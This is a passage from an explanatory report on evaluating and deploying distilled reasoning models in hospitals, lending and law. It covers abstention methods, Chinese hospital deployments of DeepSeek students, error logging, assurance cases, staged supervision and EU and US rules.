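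In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tested a version of the idea that uses less compute, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. The method stops a trace after each step, samples five short continuations, and computes the entropy of their answers. If the entropy never rises from one step to the next, the method flags the answer as reliable. It uses about 1,500 tokens per question, whereas voting over 40 complete traces uses about 12,000.

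Flagged answers from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were right more often than its other answers, by 9.6 percentage points on grade-school problems and 27.5 points on the harder problems of MATH-500. For R1's 7B student, flagged answers to grade-school problems were also right far more often than the rest, but the flag appeared on only 1.3% of those problems (about 17 answers) and 0.6% of MATH-500 (about 3). At those rates, a clinic that accepted only flagged answers would send nearly every patient to a doctor.

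The failure may have more to do with the test conditions than with the student. Cochran limited each trace to 600 tokens and each continuation to 150, so that all the models followed the same procedure. The student scored 23.4% on MATH-500 under these limits, whereas Kim and colleagues had measured 92.2% for the same student when it had room to finish. Most of the sampled "answers" were probably intermediate numbers from unfinished calculations, which would naturally disagree with one another.

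Simpler signals did better. The number of times entropy rose still predicted errors in R1's student. The entropy after the last step separated right from wrong answers better than the flag did, for all four models on both sets of problems. That comparison is biased towards final entropy, because the researcher marked each model on the majority answer among the same five answers used to calculate the entropy. Even so, a hospital that wants to try this approach should start by having the student generate several complete answers and comparing them. This takes a lot of computation for R1's students, because their traces are long.

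The study tested a distilled student only on answerable questions from two mathematics benchmarks. It therefore didn't test unfamiliar cases, and it can't show whether five answers would disagree when a question omits a necessary fact. All five might use the same invented number.

### Prompts, probes and training

The remedy with the best evidence on distilled students is also the easiest to apply. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, that describes when a model should abstain. With it, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained on more of the questions they should not answer, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that the prompt improves a model's grasp of uncertainty. A lender can still use one, and can list in it the facts that every file must contain. The prompt helped with many kinds of unanswerable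 question, but its effect on long ward notes or contracts would need a separate test.

A probe could detect that a question lacks necessary information even when the student's answer doesn't mention it. Developers would record the student's activations at the end of complete and incomplete questions, then train the probe to tell them apart. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 study that looked for signs of unanswerable questions in the hidden states of overconfident models, but it predates R1 and so could not have tested R1's students. The medical step audit did use a probe on a distilled student, but to assess steps in a trace rather than to detect gaps in a question, and the test questions resembled the ones the probe was trained on.

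If developers make incomplete questions by deleting all the context, as in the mathematics and medical parts of AbstentionBench, those questions are much shorter than the complete ones, and a probe can score well by detecting length. Replacing the necessary fact with an irrelevant one of the same length would prevent this. The developers should then set the probe's threshold and, without changing it, test the probe on a kind of gap that was absent from its training, such as a missing date if it learned from missing doses.

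Training a student to abstain would address the cause more directly. The supervised stage of Tülu 3's training improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a key fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data had few such questions, and distillation data filtered for right answers probably has few too. A developer could start by adding incomplete versions of the training questions, with traces that identify what is missing and end without an answer.

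Reinforcement learning can use the same pairs. When a program has removed the premise, abstaining is the right response and can be rewarded automatically. What the student learns then depends on the proportion of incomplete questions. Suppose that half the questions are incomplete, that right answers and justified abstentions each earn 1, that everything else earns 0, and that the student can answer 40% of the complete questions. Always answering earns 0.2 on average and always abstaining earns 0.5, so a student that can't tell the two kinds of question apart learns to abstain every time. If only 10% are incomplete, always answering earns 0.36 and always abstaining earns 0.1, so the same student learns never to abstain. Telling the two kinds apart perfectly would earn more than either strategy in both cases, but the student may settle on always answering or always abstaining before it learns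 to do so.

Subtracting $c$ for each wrong answer makes the reward match the threshold rule, but only for the mix of cases in training. The student could still answer too often in a clinic with more unfamiliar patients. None of these five studies trained a distilled student to abstain and then tested it on a new kind of case.

A hospital or lender can test any of these methods on its own files. It takes 100 complete files, copies each with one deciding fact removed, and counts the student's abstentions in both sets. Abstentions are a useful sign of a missing fact if the student abstains on 60 incomplete files and 5 complete ones, but not if it abstains on 75 and 72, which is roughly the pattern of the s1.1 models on news. A few lines of ordinary code can catch some gaps before the student answers, for example by stopping a loan application with an empty debt field or flagging a question about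 a law that took effect after the student's training ended.

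## Evidence from organisations that already use these models

Hospitals that use student models daily could learn from their own patients how often the models are wrong on unusual cases. China is the main example, because many of its hospitals installed DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release and announced it publicly. At least 300 had done so by early March 2025, according to Shen's South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*.

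### What hospitals disclosed

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By June 2025 they had found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of these hospitals. The first dated from 10 February, and 37 of the 58 were in place within a month.

| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments |
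| --- | --- |
| That the model was R1 | 26 (45%) |
| An assessment before deployment | 21 (36%) |
| Results of an assessment | 13 (22%) |
| Risks and countermeasures | 5 (9%) |
| The test cases and methods behind the results | 0 |

The other 32 deployments have no version listed. Even "R1" is ambiguous, because the review doesn't distinguish the full model from the models distilled from it.

Some hospitals may have tested their models without publishing the results, so 36% is a minimum. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless think that most hospitals had no comprehensive assessment, because they deployed so soon after the release. This seems likely for the more demanding uses. Hospitals intended 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication, and a proper test of treatment advice is hard to finish in a few weeks.

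Twelve of the 13 sets of results were accuracy figures, and the other was a response time of under three seconds. Hospitals reported 90–100% accuracy in diagnosis, while published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a known answer found 62–89%. For treatment recommendations, hospitals reported 85–95% and studies found 64–87%. The hospitals' figures could still be right, since a hospital may have adapted the model to one narrow task. But nobody outside the hospitals can check the figures or tell how many of the test patients were unusual.

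One hospital's 100% score was for negative pathology sections, which are tissue samples with no sign of disease. If the test contained only such samples, a model that called every sample healthy would also score 100%.

The published studies are also a weak basis for comparison. Their median test had 21 cases, and a model that got all 21 right could still have a failure rate of 13%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. None of the 27 studies tested a model that a hospital had deployed, and none examined help with writing clinical notes, which was the purpose of half the deployments.

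*Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much more informative test, published by researchers at a Swiss hospital. They ran six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on the hospital's French records. Yesil doesn't describe any of them as distilled reasoning models, but they are the size a hospital might choose. The researchers scored several tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses items or reports false ones. Llama 3.1 scored 0.998 at finding a fact hidden in a record. The best of the six scored 0.34 at finding details that would identify a patient, while an ordinary model trained for that task scored 0.94. Clinicians also found invented content in 55% of one model's translations.

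If that hospital had announced only its best result, the public would have heard of a small model with near-perfect accuracy. The announcements in China may be similarly selective, and readers would have no way to tell.

*医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识*, a Chinese expert consensus on deploying DeepSeek in medical institutions, contains advice on evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, date its release to 29 March 2025, when at least 37 of the 58 deployments were already running.

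### Full model or student?

*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence that hospitals use the distilled versions of DeepSeek's models. It covers announcements up to 20 March 2025. Of 20 top-ranked hospitals, six named the size of the model they used. Four had the full 671-billion-parameter model, one had both the full model and the 70B student, and one had the 32B student.

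The pattern was different at ten other hospitals, which ranged from large regional centres to smaller ones. Four named the 32B student, three named the 70B student, one named both, and only two had the full model. Lv and colleagues chose early adopters, so these ten can't be used to estimate a national percentage, but they show that some hospitals relied on students alone.

The hospitals listed both administrative and clinical uses for their distilled models. A hospital in Jinzhou listed document handling and contract review for its 32B model, while Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital listed treatment recommendations for its 70B model.

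Cost explains much of the choice between the 32B student and the full model. Lv and colleagues estimate that the student costs 100,000–300,000 yuan a year and the full model at least 2 million. They suggest running the student on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold it uncompressed. A hospital that followed their advice would therefore have to run a compressed copy, and readers couldn't tell this from an announcement that it uses a "32B" model.

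The paper concludes that student models are good enough for routine tasks such as checking medical records, but it cites only "ongoing practices" and gives no error rates. Two of its eight authors work for a company that builds hospital AI with DeepSeek's models. The paper also says that DeepSeek learns in real time and so stays up to date with clinical data, but a downloaded model's parameters stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it. A hospital that believed the claim might never check how its student model handles a revised guideline.

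Peking University Third Hospital announced that it had connected both the full R1 and a distilled version to its medical systems, but didn't give the distilled version's size. A team at Fuzhou University in Fujian province installed R1-70B and planned to offer it to several hospitals, according to Fujian Daily's *福医二院正式接入DeepSeek*. R1-70B is a distilled model, and is DeepSeek's only version of R1 at that size.

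The larger systems of 2026 are harder to classify as distilled or not. West China Hospital built its own model, which Lv and colleagues list at 72 billion parameters. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes the hospital's current system as more than 10 general models and over 50 specialised ones. It also reports that Med-Go, a model from a Shanghai hospital, is used at 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals. The article doesn't give Med-Go's size or say what either system was built from, so neither can count as evidence about distilled students.

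### Use, speed and trials

Medical staff may make little use of a model that their hospital has installed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it to help write clinical records. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so staff interested in AI may be over-represented and real use could be lower.

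A lack of reported problems with a hospital's installed model may not show that the model is safe, because few doctors may be using it. At the Shanghai hospital behind Med-Go, some clinicians hesitated to use it at first because answers took 20 to 40 seconds, according to China Daily.

Liu and colleagues ran a cross-sectional survey, as did Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China*. Such surveys collect answers at one point in time, so they can establish who has a model and what staff think of it, but not whether a patient later turned out to have a different disease.

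When hospitals publish figures from daily use, they mostly report time. According to Fujian Daily (2025), one Fujian hospital said the average time doctors spent on a discharge record fell from 45 minutes to about 8. West China Hospital said its system generated more than 1.1 million records in 2025 and saved over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) reports a 40-fold gain in efficiency for patient follow-up.

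Saving time is a benefit, but it can't replace accuracy. Some of the 37 minutes saved on a discharge record may be time a doctor used to spend checking the facts. Yang and colleagues measured 97.7% accuracy for R1 on facts from discharge summaries. At that rate, a record with 50 facts would contain about one error, and a doctor would need to read the record closely to find it.

A few projects have measured errors. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a locally run DeepSeek system that checks nursing records. After its introduction, omissions fell from 7.19% to 1.79% and logical inconsistencies from 9.35% to 0.72%. These figures count mistakes in the nurses' records and don't measure the model's own mistakes, including false alarms. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of nurses knowing that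 their records are checked.

Randomised trials avoid that problem because chance decides who gets the model. Of the 176 articles on clinical decision support that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, two were randomised trials and 120 were cross-sectional studies. Across all 353 articles in the review, they rated 67% as low quality and 7% as high, and found no randomised trial that measured outcomes important to patients. Their search ended in November 2025, so it would have missed any trial published in 2026.

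### Why complaints and lawsuits reveal so little

Wang and Zhou found no medical liability dispute over AI software in China's public case database, although rumours of such cases were common. One widely shared but invented story described a hearing at a Beijing court on 13 March 2025, in which a family claimed 3 million yuan from a hospital, a developer and a doctor over an AI misdiagnosis.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Wang and Zhou completed their search within a year of R1's release, and lawsuits take time. Chinese rules also treat AI as an aid and leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. If a student model suggests the wrong disease and the doctor accepts it, the patient's file may show only the doctor's mistake.

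Incident databases are similarly limited because they depend on what journalists and users notice. The AI Incident Database includes a South China Morning Post report, *DeepSeek AI mania takes over China*, whose headline is about how widely people use DeepSeek and doesn't mention an error.

The number of complaints can be far lower than the number of errors. Suppose a student model drafts 10,000 notes and makes a serious error in 3% of them, or 300 notes. Doctors catch and correct 270 without telling anyone. Of the 30 errors that reach patients, staff or patients report three. The hospital then receives complaints about only 1% of the model's serious errors and 10% of those that reached patients.

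The figures are invented, but the effect they illustrate is general. More complaints might mean that the student model got worse, that doctors became less careful, or that the hospital made complaining easier. The gap may also be widest on unfamiliar cases, because a doctor who rarely sees a disease is less likely to notice a wrong statement about it. A junior doctor at a community clinic may catch fewer errors than a specialist using the same model.

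### What to log

Hospitals could recover much of this information by recording what doctors change. For each case, the software would save the student model's input, reasoning trace and answer, the doctor's final version, and a reason for any correction, which the doctor would select with one tap, such as "wrong fact", "something missing" or "style". When Med-Go and a doctor disagree, the doctor decides, and the disagreement is worth recording.

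Corrections alone give a biased count. Doctors change some drafts for style and miss errors in others, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the drafts that nobody changed. Suppose that doctors edit 20% of drafts. Reviewers find that 30% of the edited drafts originally had a factual error, and that 2% of the unedited ones still have one. The student's error rate is then

$$0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.02 = 7.6\%.$$

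Corrections would have revealed only 6 of those 7.6 points. The other 1.6 points are more urgent because those errors stayed in patients' records.

As in a step audit, reviewers shouldn't know whether a draft came from a model. For a small random share of cases, doctors should also write down their own diagnosis before they see the student model's, because a doctor who has just read a confident argument for pneumonia may agree too easily.

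The log also has to record which model file and settings produced each draft. This is essential when a hospital has two versions of a model, as Peking University Third Hospital does. For example, a full model might be right on 90% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones, and its student on 85% and 50%. If 80% of the cases staff send to the full model are hard and 90% of those they send to the student are routine, the full model scores 74% overall and the student 81.5%. The student would appear more accurate despite being worse on both kinds of case, so the log also has to record how hard each case was.

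For the same reason, staff should use rules they set in advance to mark unfamiliar cases, such as those involving a rare disease, a drug approved after the student's training ended, or a missing test result. A simple random sample may contain too few of these cases to score separately, so reviewers should sample them more heavily, then weight the results to match the clinic's real mix of cases.

### Finding out what happened to the patient

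A reviewer can spot a note that contradicts the patient's file, but a wrong diagnosis may look sensible until the disease develops. Hospitals therefore need to compare the student model's suggestions with later evidence, such as biopsy results, readmissions and revised diagnoses.

Hospitals also have to follow the patients for whom the student model raised no concern. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 breathless patients have a clot in the lung, and the model flags 150 patients, 80 of whom have one. If the hospital scans only those 150, its records will show 80 clots, all flagged by the model. The records will leave out the 20 patients whose clots it missed, some of whom may go to another hospital or die at home.

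Scanning everyone would be expensive and expose healthy people to radiation. A phone call after 30 days to a random sample of the other 850 would find some of the missed clots, and a search of regional records would find more. Hospitals that have made follow-up much faster with AI are well placed to do this, if the calls ask about new diagnoses and a person checks the answers.

To learn whether a student model improves care, a hospital could introduce it on some wards before others, in random order. Even a modest improvement takes many patients to detect. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful errors from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

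$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a fall from 5% to 4%, that is about 6,700 in each group, and more if the hospital assigns whole wards instead of individual patients. West China Hospital's system produces enough records for such a study. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, which makes sense only if they run the same model in the same way.

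A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so if a distilled model wrongly rejects sound businesses in an unfamiliar industry, those errors don't show up as bad loans. Loan officers could reconsider a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the model's assessment, and the bank could then track the loans they approve.

In legal work, the outcome may not be known for years, if ever. A contract clause that the student model misread may do no harm until the parties have a dispute. Appeals come sooner, but they cover only cases that someone chose to contest, and a higher court can overturn a decision for reasons unrelated to the model. A law firm would get usable error rates much faster by having a second lawyer do a random sample of the model's tasks from scratch and compare the results.

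## Building the case for deployment

A hospital may have test scores, an audit of reasoning steps and a plan for logging errors, and still not know whether these justify using a student model. Safety engineers organise such a decision with an assurance case, called a safety case when the concern is physical harm. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, car manufacturing and healthcare now use it too.

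### Claim, argument and evidence

The main claim of an assurance case names a system, a use and a setting, for example, "This student is acceptably safe for suggesting diagnoses to doctors who treat breathless adults at this hospital." Engineers split the claim into smaller ones they can test. Here they might claim that the student rarely omits a dangerous disease, that the software keeps unsuitable cases from reaching it, and that doctors aren't misled when the student is wrong.

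The argument in an assurance case explains why the evidence supports each claim. For example, the 14B model distilled from R1 correctly answered 83.5% of a set of cancer exam questions. That score supports a claim about patients with breathlessness only if someone can argue that the questions resemble those patients' cases, and trying to write that argument down shows how weak it is.

The case also includes the limits of use, the conditions under which the claim holds. If the hospital starts using the student model for children, the claim does not cover that use, even though no test result has changed.

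Engineers begin by identifying possible harms. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause it. In the hospital, the hazard is a list of suggestions that omits a clot in the lung, and the hazardous event is a doctor reading the list and no longer looking for a clot. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

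Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines of such cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method.

Their main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. Most argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. A traditional safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system is retired. In aviation, for example, engineers reduce risk through the design of an engine, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one step in the safety argument.

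Safety engineers also object to safety cases that omit the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In one published outline, test results directly support a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those tests are enough. They call the worst result "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made.

Some AI researchers distrust safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, so the complaint applies to the version of the method used in AI.

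The AI version is partly defensible, because Clymer and colleagues, whose framework is one of the main targets of the criticism, deliberately limited it to deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt it to training. Starting earlier also wouldn't change the fact that nobody can calculate a language model's error rate from its architecture and training data, the way engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design. The argument therefore has to rely more on tests in AI than in aviation.

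This criticism is hard to answer for a hospital that downloads a finished student model, because the hospital took no part in training the model and can't supply evidence about how it was trained. But the hospital chooses the model, builds the software around it, trains the staff, monitors the results and decides when to stop using it. Its case for deployment can cover these responsibilities, and should list the missing evidence about the model's training as a gap.

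### A hospital's case for a 14B student

A hypothetical hospital admits 6,000 breathless adults a year. It wants R1's 14B student to read each admission note and suggest up to three diagnoses, as a check against missed diseases. The doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the list. The student doesn't read scans, recommend treatment or decide who goes home.

The hospital excludes children, pregnant patients and anyone who needs treatment within minutes. It also excludes notes that lack vital signs or a list of medicines, and patients who take a drug approved after the student model's training ended. Ordinary software enforces these exclusions before a note reaches the student.

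Next, the hospital decides how much harm it will accept. About 10% of its breathless patients, or 600 a year, have a disease that could kill them quickly, such as a clot or a heart attack. The hospital assumes that when the list omits such a disease, one doctor in ten will drop a correct suspicion. If it will accept no more than three such events a year, the highest acceptable rate of omissions $m$ satisfies

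$$600 \times m \times 0.10 = 3,$$

which gives $m = 5\%$. Other hospitals would choose other numbers. The calculation's main use is to connect the limit to patients, so that a manager who wants to relax it to 10% can see that this would mean six events a year.

A student model could meet the 5% limit by listing a clot for every patient, which would lead to many needless scans. The hospital therefore also limits how often the model lists a dangerous disease that a panel of doctors considers unreasonable to suspect. It allows this in at most 15% of 300 patients who turned out to have nothing dangerous.

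The table lists a test for each foreseeable change from the student's training data. A miss occurs when the displayed list omits a dangerous disease the patient had.

| Situation | Test | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual mix of dangerous diseases | 311 past patients | 9 misses |
| Two diseases at once | 61 past patients with both confirmed | 2 misses |
| Rare causes of breathlessness | 61 past patients from several hospitals | 2 misses |
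| Patients over 85 | 61 past patients | 2 misses |
| Hurried notes full of abbreviations | 61 notes from night shifts | 2 misses |
| Wrong diagnosis suggested in a referral letter | 100 notes, with and without the suggestion | Right diagnosis drops out in 5 pairs |
| Deciding fact missing | 100 complete notes, and copies with one fact removed | Software stops at least 90 copies and at most 10 complete notes |
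| Drug newer than the student | 100 notes that mention one | Software stops all of them |

Software has to catch the missing facts because this student hardly ever declines to answer, as the news test by Kini and colleagues showed.

### How many patients the test needs

By the rule of three, about 60 dangerous cases without a miss would show that the miss rate is below 5%. But a student that misses only 2% of such cases would pass this test just 30% of the time, so the hospital would probably reject it even though it comfortably meets the limit.

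Allowing a few misses solves this, as long as the hospital fixes the number in advance. For $k$ permitted misses, it needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

The left side is the probability that a student exactly at the 5% limit would pass.

| Misses allowed | Patients needed | Chance that a student with a 2% miss rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
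| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

The hospital chooses 311. For each of the four smaller groups it accepts a looser limit of 10%, which it can establish with 61 patients and at most 2 misses. A student with a 2% miss rate in every group has an 88% chance of passing each group's test but only about a 60% chance of passing all four. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if one group fails. It could exclude that group from the intended use or test a new and larger sample, but it shouldn't keep drawing samples of 61 until one passes.

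The referral rule raises the number of patients needed again. The hospital runs the student three times on each case, and if the leading diagnoses differ, the software withholds the list and shows the doctor a message that it has no suggestion. On the cancer questions, the 14B student gave the same answer all three times in 72% of cases. If that rate holds here, the hospital needs about 432 patients with dangerous diseases to get 311 displayed lists. With these patients making up 10% of admissions, that takes about nine months of past records.

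Before it relies on this rule, the hospital has to use data from past patients to check that disagreement identifies the cases the student gets wrong. A confidence score would need the same check.

### Whether to show the reasoning

If doctors will see the traces, the hospital adds a step audit, in which two experts check 300 steps from 100 traces without knowing where each step came from. To pass, no more than 5% of the steps can contain serious errors. A 14B student model may well fail, since Jiang and colleagues' main judge found errors of some kind in 37.9% of the steps written by a medical student model of that size, although many of those errors would not count as serious.

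The hospital could then hide the traces and instead show doctors the sentences from the patient's note and the hospital's guidelines that are relevant to each suggested disease. A search program can find these sentences without using the student model. Doctors can check them against the patient, whereas non-specialists may miss a false statement about how a disease behaves.

### What the case leaves unproved

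Even if the student passes every test, the hospital should state the remaining gaps in its case on the first page. Past records contain only the diseases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so the test can't include clots that everyone missed. The results come from last year's patients and are little evidence of how the student would handle a new virus. Sixty-one patients with rare diseases can't represent hundreds of rare diseases, and the student could fail completely on one of them and still pass.

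The least certain figure is the assumed one in ten doctors who will drop a correct suspicion when the student's list omits it. At a miss rate of 2%, the student would omit a dangerous disease only about 12 times a year, so it would take years of daily use to learn how doctors respond. The hospital could find out sooner by giving doctors past notes with deliberately incomplete lists. If two doctors in ten dropped the right diagnosis, the 5% limit would have to fall to 2.5%, and the test of 311 patients would no longer be large enough.

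For each gap, the case should specify what evidence would make the hospital stop using the student model. The hospital might suspend it after two serious omissions in a month, or when a national guideline changes how a disease on the list is diagnosed.

### Introducing the student in stages

An organisation can loosen its supervision of an AI system as evidence builds up. Suppose a system prescribes from a short list of low-risk treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

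If the physician found no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients, that limit would fall to 0.6%. But a problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100, and a 39% chance among the first 500. Supervision could therefore loosen before anyone has seen how the system handles such a patient. Loosening it this early is easier to defend because the short list of treatments limits the possible harm.

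A pilot in Utah loosens supervision in a similar way. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The pilot covers routine prescription renewals by Doctronic, a company not known to use a distilled model. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later prescriptions are randomly sampled for safety review. Counting each class separately is better than using one overall total, because a good record with blood pressure drugs is little evidence of safety with diabetes drugs. However, a 10% sample is an unreliable way to detect serious errors, because if the system made five, the chance of sampling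 at least one would be only 41%.

Utah's medical licensing board disagreed with the state about whether this was enough, and in an April 2026 letter it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the Utah Department of Commerce sent the next day. An assurance case gives each side specific claims to challenge, but it can't settle how much risk patients should bear.

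The invented hospital could first run the student for five weeks with its lists hidden from doctors. At 500 patients a month, that would include about 60 patients with a dangerous disease. One ward could then use the lists, with a second doctor reviewing every case in which the student and the first doctor disagreed. The hospital should move to each new stage after a set number of dangerous and unusual cases, because the total number of patients could rise quickly in a month of mostly mild asthma, with few such cases among them.

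### When the student changes

A hospital can't rely on someone else's approval of the teacher model, because the student has different parameters, makes different mistakes and may lack some of the teacher's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of their source models' safety training.

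The case therefore needs a record of where the student came from: the base model, the exact teacher, who wrote the traces, how the developer filtered them, and whether the teacher could see the answers while writing. The last item matters because traces written with the answer in view badly damaged R1's 7B student. The record should also include the licence for the teacher's output. The Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, within a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. A hospital that downloads a volunteer's student may not know which kind of distillation produced it, and could lose support for the model or face a legal dispute after building a service on it.

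Some of these facts will be missing for almost any downloaded student. The hospital can test for the effects of bad traces but can't reconstruct the traces themselves, so an undocumented student needs more testing than a documented one with the same scores.

Any change to the student makes a new system to test. The structure of the case helps to show which claims the change affects.

| Change | What to repeat |
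| --- | --- |
| New teacher, new traces or further training | Every test, including safety and abstention |
| Quantization, new software or new hardware | Every answer test, on the exact file and machine |
| New prompt, token limit or thinking mode | Answer, consistency and missing-fact tests |
| New medical guideline, same student | Affected cases, with the right answers marked again |

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change is harmless. Suppose the uncompressed 14B student misses 6 of the 311 dangerous cases and a 4-bit copy misses 12. The difference is less than 2 percentage points, but the copy exceeds the limit of 9 misses and fails.

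The hospital also needs new test cases from time to time. A student exactly at the 5% limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the hospital tried ten such students on separate samples, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least one. If it instead uses the same 311 patients every time, developers will gradually adjust the prompt and settings to suit those patients.

### How a lender and a law firm would differ

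A lender can leave more of the work to ordinary software. The student might extract debts, assets and dates from a company's file, while a program calculates the ratios and compares them with the lender's limits. The lender would set separate acceptance limits for extraction errors and for the final decision. It can make thousands of test cases by changing figures, but it also needs real files from unfamiliar industries, and it must track what happens to some of the applicants it rejected. A US lender that rejects an applicant has to give specific reasons, and it shouldn't copy them from the student's trace, which may leave out what influenced the answer.

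A law firm usually has too few similar cases for these statistics. Even if the student made no errors on forty contracts of one type, its error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The firm's case would therefore rest more on checking each piece of work. A lawyer would read every cited authority, confirm that it is still good law, and compare the student's summary with the contract. The statement of intended use should name the jurisdictions and the date of the law. The firm should also have a second lawyer do a sample of the work from scratch, because checking what the student wrote doesn't reveal issues it left out.

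### European rules and who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding rules, but as of December 2026 its main duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, which includes much diagnostic software.

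Providers will then need a system for managing risks throughout the product's life, records of its training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they must also keep a plan for monitoring the system after release. The Act sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of unfamiliar cases, so providers must justify their own, much as the hypothetical hospital did.

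Under the July regulation, a high-risk system already lawfully in use before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, at which point it must comply in full. Retraining a student with a new teacher would very likely count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether quantization would. An organisation might therefore keep an old student to avoid the compliance work, even when new guidelines have made the student's answers out of date.

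The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers wherever they are based. A company that builds a diagnostic product around R1's 14B student is the provider. So is a hospital that builds its own tool, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. A hospital that buys a finished product is normally only its deployer, with lighter duties, but it becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a high-risk purpose to one that was not high-risk.

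The provider of the student as a general-purpose model is harder to identify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Distillation on 800,000 samples uses far less. By this test, DeepSeek would not take on a model provider's duties for the students it made from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba's duties would cover only the base models. The test is indicative, and a court could decide differently. Either way, the teacher's developer isn't the provider of a student trained by someone else, and the duties for the clinical system fall on whoever built it.

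### Medical software in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, sets out the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must also let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces this condition.

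The hypothetical hospital's tool reads only text and leaves the decision to a doctor, so it might qualify. A reasoning trace may not contain the real basis for the recommendation, so showing one to the doctor would be a doubtful way to meet the condition about independent review. It would be better to show the relevant passages from the note and guidelines.

The guidance gives little help on this point because it doesn't specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). A day after publishing it, the FDA withdrew separate 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). A hospital with an exempt tool therefore has to decide for itself what evidence is enough.

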